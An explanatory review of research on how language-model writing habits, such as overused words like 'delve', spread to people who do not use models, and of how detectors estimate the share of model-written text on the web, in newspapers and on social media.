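# Measuring how AI model outputs spread into the writing and beliefs of people who do not use them

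## What counts as model influence on people who do not use models?

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on a very large body of human writing, then adjusts it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate well. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have studied whether the text these systems produce changes how people write, speak and think. The text could also affect people who never use a chatbot, because they still read model output on web pages and in emails, and talk with people who use one every day.

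Tracing that influence depends on models writing differently from people. They do, and later training seems to be part of the reason. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, record which one a human rater (or a model used in place of one) preferred, and tune the model towards the preferred answers. A slight preference, repeated over many thousands of comparisons, can become a regular feature of the model's writing.

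Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on Llama, which Meta publishes in versions from before and after the later training. They had each version continue about 10,000 medical abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" more than eighty times as often as the earlier one, and "underscore" nearly thirty times as often. Because the two versions also differ in other ways, Juzek and Ward ran an experiment with participants recruited mostly in Africa, to resemble the people developers hire as raters. Participants saw pairs of abstracts and preferred the one with more of these words 52.4% of the time. This is only slightly above chance, but the explanation requires only a slight preference.

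Newer models favour different phrases from older ones. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found that "rather than" was seven times as frequent in papers about language processing in 2026 as in 2019. The phrase was common in the output of recent commercial models, and both human raters and the software that imitates them favoured text containing it. The cause is still uncertain, because in Tülu 3, an open model whose training stages outsiders can compare, the phrase was no more common after preference training than before.

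### Who is a non-user?

A non-user is a person who did not use a model for the text, speech or opinion being measured. A strict non-user uses no model at all. Direct use means that a model wrote or edited the text, or that the person consulted one on the topic. Exposure is how much model output, labelled or not, a person reads or hears. Second-hand influence is a change in a non-user caused by model output that reached them through other people or their texts.

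Other work defines non-users more broadly. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes people whose data an assistant handles or whose voices it picks up, along with people exposed to its output. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "indirect stakeholders", which in a medical setting includes patients' families and insurance providers. The broad term suits that paper because it is about whom designers should consult. For questions about vocabulary and belief, only exposure to model output matters.

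Whether the definition applies to the person or to the text makes an enormous difference. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users who also take part in paid online studies, and matched them to 712,930 study submissions. About 68% of these people had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, yet it had helped with only 1% of submissions. None of the 408 is a strict non-user, and around 99% of what they submitted is still non-user data, at least as far as ChatGPT goes. (Three quarters of them regularly used other AI services too, and the researchers could not see those histories.)

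Strict non-users are becoming rarer. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots. The Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at a third, although Pew changed the question in between. Non-users tend to be older, since 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Roughly seven in ten non-users told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year.

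People also read model outputs in search results. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results, 30% said they do not, and 10% were unsure. So at least 11% of adults read these summaries without using a chatbot. Someone who searches for the side effects of a drug and reads the summary has consulted a model about that drug, even if they tell a pollster they don't use chatbots. If reading these summaries counts as using a model, strict non-users make up at most 40% of US adults, and at most 30% if everyone who was unsure does read them.

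By May 2026, Google's search summaries had reached more than 2.5 billion users worldwide, while its Gemini chatbot app had 900 million monthly users (Fortune, 2026). The app had passed one billion by October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

Usage data give a lower figure than surveys do. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population, and 31.3% in the United States, used AI in the first quarter of the year. Pew's 49% covers anyone who ever uses a chatbot, which explains some of the gap. Microsoft also tracks only selected websites and apps. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), this excludes AI features built into other software, such as productivity tools. Someone whose word processor offers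 to rewrite a paragraph can therefore be a direct user without being counted, and perhaps without thinking of the feature as AI. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, written for the polling firm Gallup, reports that nearly all Americans use products with AI features and 64% do not realise it, though that figure covers AI of every kind.

Asking people directly whether they have used AI seems to miss many who have. When Sehgal and colleagues asked workers on the same research platform whether they had ever used AI on a study, 11% said yes. A second group answered through a list that hid each person's reply, and the estimate was 14%, a difference that chance could explain. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users behaved like the 408 people whose histories Sehgal and colleagues examined, roughly 43% of everyone surveyed should have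 said yes. The samples differ, so this calculation is rough, but the gap is large. Embarrassment doesn't seem to explain it, and people may forget a single use from two years ago.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also found that people underestimated their AI use. One group of participants predicted that they would use AI on 33% of a set of short tasks, while a separate group, given the choice, used it on 47%. This study tested prediction rather than memory, but both results suggest that surveys will label some users as non-users.

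Exposure is even harder to report, because most model-written text isn't labeled. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), 45.7% of 647 participants said they had used generative AI in the past two weeks to write or edit a message to somebody else. The recipients of such messages may see no sign that AI was used.

### How model output reaches a non-user

The most obvious way models influence people who do not use them is through model-written text that those people read, such as a web page or a product review. Models now write a good deal of what appears online. Klebanov (2025), in *Linguists say ChatGPT is now influencing how humans write and speak*, reports the linguist Emily Bender's view that even people who don't use AI can end up parroting it, because synthetic text fills the web and people's email.

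A non-user may also read something that a person wrote and a model edited, and the editing can change the content as well as the style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which extensive use of a model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. When models revised essays written in 2021, before such tools were widespread, the meaning changed along with the tone. Edited text can therefore carry a model's content to a reader who believes they are getting the writer's opinion.

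Conversation with users is a third route, but it works only if users retain something from their chats with a model. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* that participants who had played a picture game with a chatbot kept using its words when they later described new pictures aloud without it.

A non-user can also imitate a model indirectly, by copying a person who copied it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) warned of such "ripple effects" in their study of conference talks, *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network of speakers in which one well-connected source never gives up its preferred word. The word spread to speakers who had no contact with that source. The simulation shows that such spread is possible under its assumptions about copying,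 but real speakers may copy less.

The routes of influence leave different evidence. Researchers can in principle estimate how much model-written or model-edited text a person reads. But when a colleague picks up a model's phrase and later says it unaided, the phrase is human speech, and a count of machine text will not include it. A measure of exposure has to include these relayed words too, or it will miss the last two routes.

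### One rising word, four explanations

Early versions of ChatGPT overused the word "delve", for example. Yakura and colleagues found that the word became more common in unscripted podcast talk after ChatGPT's release and later fell back. Four things could cause such a rise, and all four could operate at once.

Direct use is the simplest way for a model's words to spread. If an author asks ChatGPT to polish an abstract and the model adds "delve", the count of that word rises even though the author's own vocabulary hasn't changed. A podcaster who reads out a script drafted by a model also adds to the count. Limiting a study to unscripted speech largely excludes copied text, which is why Yakura and colleagues screened their recordings for spontaneity. It does not exclude speakers who picked up the word over months of chatting with a model, whose vocabulary has changed through their own use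 of it.

Influence is second-hand when a speaker who doesn't use models says "delve" because they read it in colleagues' papers or heard it from a co-host. Researchers can't distinguish this speaker from a chatbot user who says the same word from podcast transcripts alone, because the transcripts don't show which speakers use models.

A shared outside cause would have changed everyone's word use at the same time. The podcast data include clear cases that chatbot use does not explain: "pandemic", "vaccine" and "mask" surged in 2020 and 2021, and "gpu", "python" and "vector" climbed between 2022 and 2024 as machine learning grew. Yakura and colleagues argue that "delve" is different because it has no obvious connection to any event or technology. That makes a topical cause unlikely, but a change in who appears on podcasts, such as an influx of academics in 2023, could still raise the count.

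Finally, the word may already have been becoming more common. Juzek and Ward note that almost all the words models overuse were becoming more frequent before language models arrived. They suggest that raters, who tend to be young, may have passed on the tastes of their generation, so that the models sped up an ordinary change in the language. To check for an existing trend, Yakura and colleagues ran a placebo test, repeating their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out at each of 28 earlier dates, when no effect should exist. On average, they found no acceleration in the words ChatGPT most favours. An old trend could explain steady growth in these words, but it doesn't easily explain an acceleration that begins at the launch. The old trend and the models may well both have contributed, in which case a researcher has to subtract the trend to find what the models added.

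The later fall in the use of "delve" is hard to classify under any definition. Some speakers probably began to avoid the word after newspapers and social media made it known as a mark of machine writing, and OpenAI's later models also used it less often. A non-user who drops "delve" for fear of sounding like a chatbot is reacting to talk about models, and may have read very little of their output. Models are part of the cause, but this is not second-hand influence in the sense of picking up a habit or belief from what they wrote.

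### The effect in symbols

Write Y(d, e) for a person's outcome. Here d is the person's own use, 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, and e is exposure to model output that arrives through other people and their texts. The outcome Y might be how often someone says "delve" per million words, or their answer on an opinion scale. The second-hand effect is then

Y(0, high) − Y(0, none).

Both terms describe the same non-user in the same year, once with a lot of exposure and once with none. Keeping d at 0 excludes the effect of direct use. Outside causes and old trends cancel out because both terms include them.

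Nobody can observe the same non-user both with and without exposure to model outputs. The outcome without exposure, Y(0, none), has also become rare, since few people who read anything online now have zero exposure. Researchers must estimate it from the years before ChatGPT, from experiments that control what people read, or from comparison series that models should not have affected.

Comparing today's users with today's non-users looks like a shortcut. Even if the two groups were alike in every other respect, which the age figures rule out, that comparison would measure Y(1, high) − Y(0, high). The total influence on a user is larger whenever non-users have moved in the same direction:

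Y(1, high) − Y(0, none) = [Y(1, high) − Y(0, high)] + [Y(0, high) − Y(0, none)].

Comparing users with non-users measures how much more models have changed users' language, but it misses the change in non-users' language. In an invented example, a person would say "delve" 10 times per million words in a world without models, 14 times as an exposed non-user, and 20 times as a user. Models have raised the users' rate by 10 and the non-users' rate by 4, so the gap between the groups is 6. If half the population are users, the average change is 7, but an analyst who multiplied the gap by the share of users would get 3. If the non-users' rate also rose to 20, the gap would be zero even though the average change would be 10.

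If exposed non-users instead avoid the word and their use of it falls to 8, the gap becomes 12, which overstates the change among users.

Misclassified users can also make a second-hand effect appear where none exists. Suppose true non-users score 10 on some measure and are unaffected by other people's model use, but a fifth of the people who call themselves non-users do use models and score 20. The supposed non-users then average 12, and an analyst who trusts the labels will report a second-hand effect of 2. People seem to report their own use poorly, so this is a serious risk for any study that relies on a survey question to identify non-users.

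Models can also influence a comparison group made up of words instead of people. Yakura and colleagues estimated how often "delve" would have been used without ChatGPT by building a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose earlier use had followed a similar path. They chose words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, but concede that they cannot rule out that ChatGPT changed the use of those words too. They argue that a difference between strongly favoured words and neutral ones would still reflect ChatGPT's preferences. This seems to be a sound argument that the influence exists, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

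## How are the words that models favour identified?

"Delve" became known as a ChatGPT word because readers noticed it. To study vocabulary more broadly, researchers need a list of model-favoured words, meaning words that models use much more often than people do in comparable text. Comparable text is the hard part to find, because a chatbot's cooking advice and a journal's abstracts about proteins differ in thousands of words, mostly because of their topics. Researchers can hold the topic roughly constant in two ways, by having a model edit a text that a person wrote or finish a sentence that a person began.

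### Editing human texts

Yakura and colleagues built the word list for their podcast study by having GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo revise more than 18,000 scientific abstracts, almost all from before ChatGPT. They gave the models three instructions: to polish the text, to improve it, or to rephrase it more clearly.

For each word, the researchers then calculated p, the share of documents that contain it, before and after editing. They added one to each count so that a word missing from one set would not produce a zero. The odds of finding the word in a document are p/(1 − p), and the comparison is

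log-odds ratio = ln[p_model/(1 − p_model)] − ln[p_human/(1 − p_human)].

A log-odds ratio of zero means that editing left the word as common as before. When GPT-3.5-turbo edited abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold, which gives a log-odds ratio of ln 380, or 5.9. The method counts documents, so an abstract that repeats a word ten times counts once.

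Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models and instructions people used on their drafts. Yakura and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 random sets of weights for the text sources, models and instructions, calculated the ratio under each set, and took the median, which they call the GPT score. "Delve" has the highest score, above 4, which means editing multiplied its odds by at least 55. "Underscore", "comprehend", "bolster" and "boast" score above 2.5, which means editing multiplied their odds by at least 12.

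The choice of instruction had little effect on these results, but the type of text had a large effect, mainly because people's word use varies with the type of text. For instance, people rarely write "underscore" in essays, so a model that uses it in every type of text has a much higher ratio in essays.

### Finishing half-sentences

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a model complete sentences, which gives it more freedom over wording than editing does. For each language, Juzek drew up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, cut each one near the middle, and had GPT-4.1-mini continue from the first half. The journalist's own second half served as the comparison text. Juzek then checked which words appeared within a 12-word stretch of each ending, so that longer model output could not inflate the counts. Juzek counted different forms of a word,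 such as "emphasized" and "emphasizing", together.

Let c_M be the number of model endings that contain a word and c_H the number of human endings that do. Juzek adds a half to each count, to avoid dividing by zero, and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. With equal numbers of model and human endings, this log prevalence ratio is

LPR = log[(c_M + 0.5)/(c_H + 0.5)].

"Additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's English endings and in none of the human ones, so its LPR is log(421.5/0.5) = log 843 = 6.74. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 model endings and 16 human ones, which gives an LPR of log(5,180.5/16.5) = log 314 = 5.75.

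"Additionally" narrowly ranks first. If a single journalist had used it, its LPR would have been log(421.5/1.5) = 5.64, and "emphasize" would have overtaken it. Readers are also far more likely to notice "emphasize", which appeared in about one in 19 model endings, against one in 240 for "additionally". Juzek calculates both the ratio, which picks out words that people hardly ever use in that position, and the plain difference between the two shares, which picks out words that models use many more times than people do. Juzek sets the LPR to zero for words that models used fewer than 20 times, because their ratios would be mostly noise.

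Some topical words still end up on the lists. "Conservationist" is sixth on the English list, with 31 model uses and no human ones. Juzek and Ward had a similar problem when they compared two versions of Llama on medical abstracts. The later version used "radar" more often, but only because it repeated the word in a few abstracts about radar. The half-sentence method may also have a more general bias. A journalist finishing a sentence has facts to report and the model does not, so some of the model's extra uses of "emphasize" could be what any writer would produce with nothing specific to add.

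Juzek's rankings change little when the procedure is repeated with different random seeds, with a rank correlation of about 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order). They change much more when the model changes. The GPT ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from Anthropic's Claude Haiku and only 0.46 with the one from Google's Gemini. A list made with GPT therefore shows the words that GPT favours, some of which other models favour too.

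The words identified also depend on the genre studied. *Antislop* (2025) lists the words that 67 models most overuse relative to a human baseline, and "flickered" was among the top 120 for 98.5% of the models. "Muttered", "gaze" and "grinned" were also near the top. These are fiction words, so a researcher who studied only scientific abstracts would miss them.

### The same favourites in other languages

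Juzek made a list for each of 34 languages and examined the 200 highest-ranked words in each. Verbs meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight", such as German *betonen* and Dutch *benadrukken*, appeared in 24 of the lists. Nouns for "importance" or "priority" appeared in 20, and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18.

It is hard to know how surprising these counts are, because Juzek chose the three concepts for standing out, and with 200 words per language some overlap would happen by chance. In a second test that addresses this problem, Juzek used software that scores how similar two words are in meaning, even across languages, to find the closest match to each of the top 20 English words in every other list. The average similarity was 0.73, against 0.67 for randomly drawn English words of the same grammatical types, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The gap is small, but the software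 is crude and gave "emphasize" and its Dutch translation *beklemtonen* a similarity of just 0.47.

The overlap is also a clue about where the habits come from. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that if models acquire their favourite words in later training, and that training uses largely English material, then their favourite words in other languages should be translations of the English ones. Juzek's lists fit this prediction, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that English dominates the initial training data. The overlap alone therefore cannot show which stage of training is responsible.

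### Why do models overuse these words?

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found no evidence that ChatGPT favours certain words because they were common in its training data. ChatGPT used the 21 words they studied far more often in its abstracts than people did in other scientific abstracts, in news text or on Wikipedia. This test is indirect because OpenAI has not published its training data.

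Samples of English from various countries don't settle whether "delve" comes from the English of the workers who rate model answers, for example in Nigeria, as a popular theory holds. The samples showed no region where the words that models favour were especially common, but most contain only about a million words. In medical abstracts from 2020, "delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words. At that rate, a million-word sample would be expected to contain it once or not at all, so a real regional preference could easily go unnoticed.

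There is better evidence that the habits arise after the initial training. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had versions of models from before and after the later training continue human-written openings. The AI detector Pangram, which estimates whether a model wrote a text, flagged 9.2% of the earlier versions' output and 98.5% of the later versions'. Models produced both sets of text, so the detector must have been responding largely to a style that the later training added.

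Later training has several stages, and the one that uses human raters' feedback has received the most attention. Juzek and Ward's first experiment on raters' tastes was inconclusive. They asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Participants tended to reject abstracts that had "delve" in the opening sentence but otherwise showed no clear preference. This was partly because of the design, in which the researchers told ChatGPT to add particular words to the abstracts and the words did not always fit.

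Their second experiment, which found a slight preference for overused words, avoided that problem. Llama wrote hundreds of drafts of each abstract from the same keywords, and Juzek and Ward paired the draft with the most overused words with the one that had the fewest. "Nuanced" was an exception to the preference. It had increased more than any other word between the two versions of Llama, yet when the draft with more overused words contained it, participants chose that draft only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that people had come to associate "nuanced" with AI. If so, no experiment run today can fully recreate the judgements of raters who worked before these words became associated with AI.

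The experiment also does not show why raters would like such words, or whether human feedback caused the difference between Llama's two versions. The raters' age, region or dialect could explain the preference, or they may be skimming unfamiliar text and taking certain words as a sign of quality.

Llama's later version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, usually before any training on preferences. Juzek and Ward considered it an unlikely source of word overuse, but newer evidence makes it look more important. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to simple requests. Told to "pick a word", they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Word frequency does not explain this, since "serendipity" ranked 113th among the 122 different answers by frequency in ordinary text. Parikh also examined three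 open training pipelines with public intermediate versions. Supervised fine-tuning moved the models furthest towards the popular answers, and the later stages changed little. Picking a single word is very different from writing an abstract, so this result may not apply to the overuse of "underscore".

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" through the company's own training. Use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had been training an optional "Nerdy" personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the automatic reward for that personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The reward applied only when the personality was switched on, but mentions rose almost as fast, proportionally, when it was off. OpenAI later found many examples that mentioned goblins in the fine-tuning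 data for GPT-5.5, and says that reusing a model's own outputs as training examples can reinforce such a habit.

The goblin example suggests that the two explanations are compatible. A reward can lead one model to favour a word, and that model's answers can then be used to fine-tune the next. A word that first appears during fine-tuning may therefore come from an earlier preference, perhaps that of a different model's raters.

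Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because outsiders can compare their training stages, but those models may not represent commercial ones well. *Not X, but When* (2026) studied a Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction that chatbots overuse. People used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters and commercial models between 2.4 and 8.7 times, but ten of twelve open models used it at a rate below 0.5. Whatever causes the habit in commercial models was largely absent from these open ones. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, covered six model families, comparing human text with text from each model before and after later training. That reduces the reliance on Llama, but a before-and-after comparison still makes it hard to separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of preference training.

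Overall, the case that later training creates most of these habits is strong. Human raters' tastes probably contribute, but nobody has shown how much.

### Why word lists go out of date

The words that models favour change as developers update the models. The odds ratio for "delve" in edited arXiv abstracts was about 380 with GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 with GPT-4-turbo, 40 with GPT-4o and 0.7 with GPT-5. The last figure means that GPT-5 removes the word slightly more often than it adds it. GPT-5 has also stopped overusing most of the other words on the early list, while more recent models have started to overuse "goblin" and "rather than". A fall in "delve" after 2024 is therefore weak evidence that models are influencing people less.

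Yakura and colleagues based their score only on the three early models because they wanted to track the influence of the versions of ChatGPT people used in 2023 and early 2024. That makes sense for those years, but a study of 2026 would need a new list of words.

Juzek had the opposite problem, using a 2025 model to study news from 2023 and 2024. A newer model may have learned from text written after ChatGPT's release. If people had started using a word more often for unrelated reasons, the model could have learned it from them, and the word would wrongly seem to have spread from models to people. Juzek's comparison with older models makes this less of a worry. The English ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with one from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the older model already showed the broad pattern, even though the preference for individual words such as "delve" has changed a great deal.

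### Avoiding a circular list

A list can also be circular. Juzek and Ward began with words that had become more common in medical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. They started from the largest increase, removed words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and stopped at 50. They then kept the 21 that ChatGPT also overused. This is a reasonable way to find words worth explaining, but the rise of those 21 words can't be used as evidence that ChatGPT changed scientific writing, because a word had to rise to get onto the list.

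Even if models had no influence, some words would become more common each year by chance, so a researcher who selected the words that rose most would always find an increase. Checking whether ChatGPT overuses those words helps a little. For example, Juzek and Ward dropped "mash", which rose tenfold, because ChatGPT isn't known to favour it. But judging whether 21 out of 50 is a lot requires knowing what share of ordinary words ChatGPT overuses.

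The editing and half-sentence methods avoid circularity because they select words by what a model does with older text, without looking at later trends. Researchers can then test whether those words became more common, as Juzek did for news and Yakura and colleagues did for podcasts, and compare them with words that the model uses about as often as people do. Picking words by hand can bring the circularity back if a researcher keeps the words already known to have become more common. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026) offers a score for word overuse that needs no manual selection. Researchers still have to choose the model, the genre and the length of the list, and need to do so before they look at the trend.

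## How much of what people read is written with a model?

Second-hand influence requires exposure, so researchers need to know how much model output people read. Because most of it is unlabelled, they usually rely on AI detectors such as Pangram.

### How AI detectors work and fail

Pangram is a supervised detector, a language model trained on texts of known origin to tell human-written text from model-written text. Its developer sells a commercial version and has released an open one, which most of the studies below use.

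Binoculars, another detector, needs no labelled examples. It measures how improbable each word of a text is according to a language model, since model-written text tends to be easier for other models to predict. It then divides that measure by how improbable one model's predictions for the same passage are according to another model, so that an unusual topic doesn't make machine text look human.

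Both kinds produce a score, and the researcher chooses the score above which to flag a text. Two numbers describe the resulting errors. Sensitivity is the share of model-written texts that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it leaves alone. The flagged share of a collection mixes correct flags with false ones:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

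Solving for the true share gives the standard correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector flags 8% of pages, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share of model-written pages is then (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. Out of 1,000 pages, models wrote about 35, and the detector catches 32 of them. People wrote the other 965, and the detector wrongly flags 48 of those. So 60% of the flags are wrong, even though the detector classifies about 95% of the pages correctly.

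When model text is rare, the estimated share depends heavily on the detector's specificity. With a specificity of 0.99, the same 8% would mean a true share of 7.9%, and with 0.93 it would mean 1.2%. The error rates therefore have to come from text similar to what is being studied, and test collections can be misleading. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set the open version of Pangram so that it flagged 1% of the human writing in a test collection. At that setting, it flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that combine English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

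Detectors also miss a lot of model-written text. The open Pangram caught 72% of the model-written English texts in one large test, but only 36% of those in other languages. Binoculars did about as well on fully generated English, but it caught 34% of the texts that people had written together with a model, compared with 94% for Pangram. Whether a study counts such mixed texts as model-written therefore depends partly on which detector it uses.

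### One web page in four

Visokay and colleagues made the most thorough estimate for the web so far. They sampled 5.1 million pages, covering January 2019 to August 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of the web roughly once a month. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, and ran the open Pangram on all of them and Binoculars on those containing English.

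The researchers used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as a baseline. Few people were publishing model-written text then, so nearly every flag had to be a false positive. To check this, they ran a newer commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 of the baseline pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. They then fitted a statistical model that estimates the detectors' errors and the true share together. In effect, it applies the correction above separately to each combination of language, page length, type of web address and position in the web's network of links.

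By this estimate, 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% for pages with addresses ending in .com and about 6% for those ending in .gov or .edu.

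The researchers also ranked websites by PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are. In the highest-ranked group, around 900 sites including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained model text. The lowest-ranked group holds 90% of all sites, mostly small businesses (such as a dog-walking service in Louisville), local organisations and personal pages, and 27.5% of its pages contained model text.

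The published margin of error for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. Nobody knows which pages from after 2021 were written by people, so a rise in flags could mean more model text or more detector mistakes. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' accuracy changed once, around the start of 2022. When they let specificity change gradually in a pilot analysis, the final figure ranged from 9% to 22%. The estimate also depends mostly on one detector, Pangram, because the second, Binoculars, flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Pangram flagged. The gap between central and peripheral sites is more certain, because it appeared in every version of the analysis that could reproduce the growth in flags.

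### Why other counts differ

The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled the same archive and used the same open detector. It found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' figure for English.

Some of this gap comes from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues estimate that if they had included short pages and skipped the step that extracts the main text, their detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of English pages. They say that range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% falls below it, so the studies must also differ in some other way.

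The detector's settings are a likely reason the two studies' estimates differ. The Pew Research Center set the threshold for the open version of Pangram to match the commercial version. At that setting, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in the other study. A stricter threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more model-written text, and Pew did not correct for the misses. If its detector caught 72% of model-written pages, correcting Pew's 10% estimate would raise it to about 13%. The detector may have caught a smaller share at Pew's threshold.

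Both studies measure the web at a given moment, including pages older than ChatGPT. New pages contain much more model text. Only 10% to 15% of Pew's pages carry a publication date, but among those dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. Pew notes that Dolezal and colleagues found the same share among newly published websites.

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, gives the highest figure, but it counts only new articles. Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles published between January 2020 and March 2026 and averaged the results. Articles written mainly by a model made up 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's launch, and have made up about half since early 2025. The detectors wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed less than 2% of the unedited model articles that Graphite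 generated as a test. Model drafts that a person has reworked may be harder to detect.

Graphite's plateau is hard to reconcile with the acceleration Visokay and colleagues report. If models wrote a steady half of new pages, their share of the whole web should rise toward one half ever more slowly. The acceleration may come from pages Graphite leaves out (such as shop and company pages), from site owners rewriting old text, or from a surge in new pages. Neither study tests these explanations.

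Newspapers publish less model text than the web at large. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the commercial detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online in summer 2025. Pangram classified 5.2% as model-written and another 3.9% as a mixture, or 9.1% in total. An independent test found that this version flags only 0.08% of human texts, so false positives have little effect on these figures. The combined share ranged from 4.3% for articles on conflict and war to 27.7% for those on weather. It was 8.0% for articles in English and 31.0% for those in other languages, mostly Spanish.

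The estimates of 9%, 10%, 24% and 50% are mostly compatible, because they describe different collections of text and only Visokay and colleagues correct for both kinds of detector error.

### Supply is not exposure

All of these figures count pages or articles equally, so a page with three visitors a year counts as much as one that a million people read. They don't measure people's exposure to model-written text, which also depends on where people spend their time.

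Suppose that 90% of page visits go to the most central group of sites and 10% to the least central. These percentages are invented, but with Visokay and colleagues' estimates for the two groups they give

0.9 × 11.6% + 0.1 × 27.5% = 13.2%.

About 13% of the pages that people viewed would then contain model text, although the share of pages on the web is 24%.

PageRank can replace the invented percentages. A site's PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there. Visokay and colleagues report this share for each of their six groups of sites, averaged over the whole period. Combining those shares with their estimates for August 2026 suggests that such a person would encounter model text on between 16% and 21% of pages. Real readers don't click at random, and some highly ranked sites, such as WordPress.org, get automatic links from other sites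 but have few readers.

Search engines also affect which articles people read. According to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*, an earlier Graphite analysis found that people had written 86% of the top Google results and 82% of the articles that chatbots cited. Search results include many old pages, so comparing them with the 50% figure for new articles exaggerates how well search engines filter out model text. Graphite suspects that model-written articles get less traffic than human ones, but has not measured this.

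The newspaper data show a similar pattern. Russell and colleagues' detector flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller papers. Opinion pages at large papers are an exception, perhaps the most important one for beliefs. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles from the same period. Readers could seldom have known, because only seven of the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand from their wider newspaper sample disclosed any use of AI.

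### Social media

Common Crawl misses most social media because it cannot reach posts behind a login or inside an app. The developer of Pangram has data closer to what people see, collected through a browser extension that checks posts for AI-written text as users scroll past them. Some users agreed to share the results, and the company analysed 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from five platforms, according to PPC Land.

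Model text was much more common on some platforms than on others. According to figures published by The Decoder, models had written 41% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words and 30% of shorter ones. The shares for longer and shorter posts were 13% and 3% on Reddit, and 10% and 12% on Substack. Max Spero, chief executive of the company that counted the posts, told 404 Media that nobody had really studied how much AI content people see. The posts in this sample were ones seen by people who had installed an AI detector, who may follow unusual accounts. The company counted each post once, however many users saw it, so the figures don't weight posts by audience.

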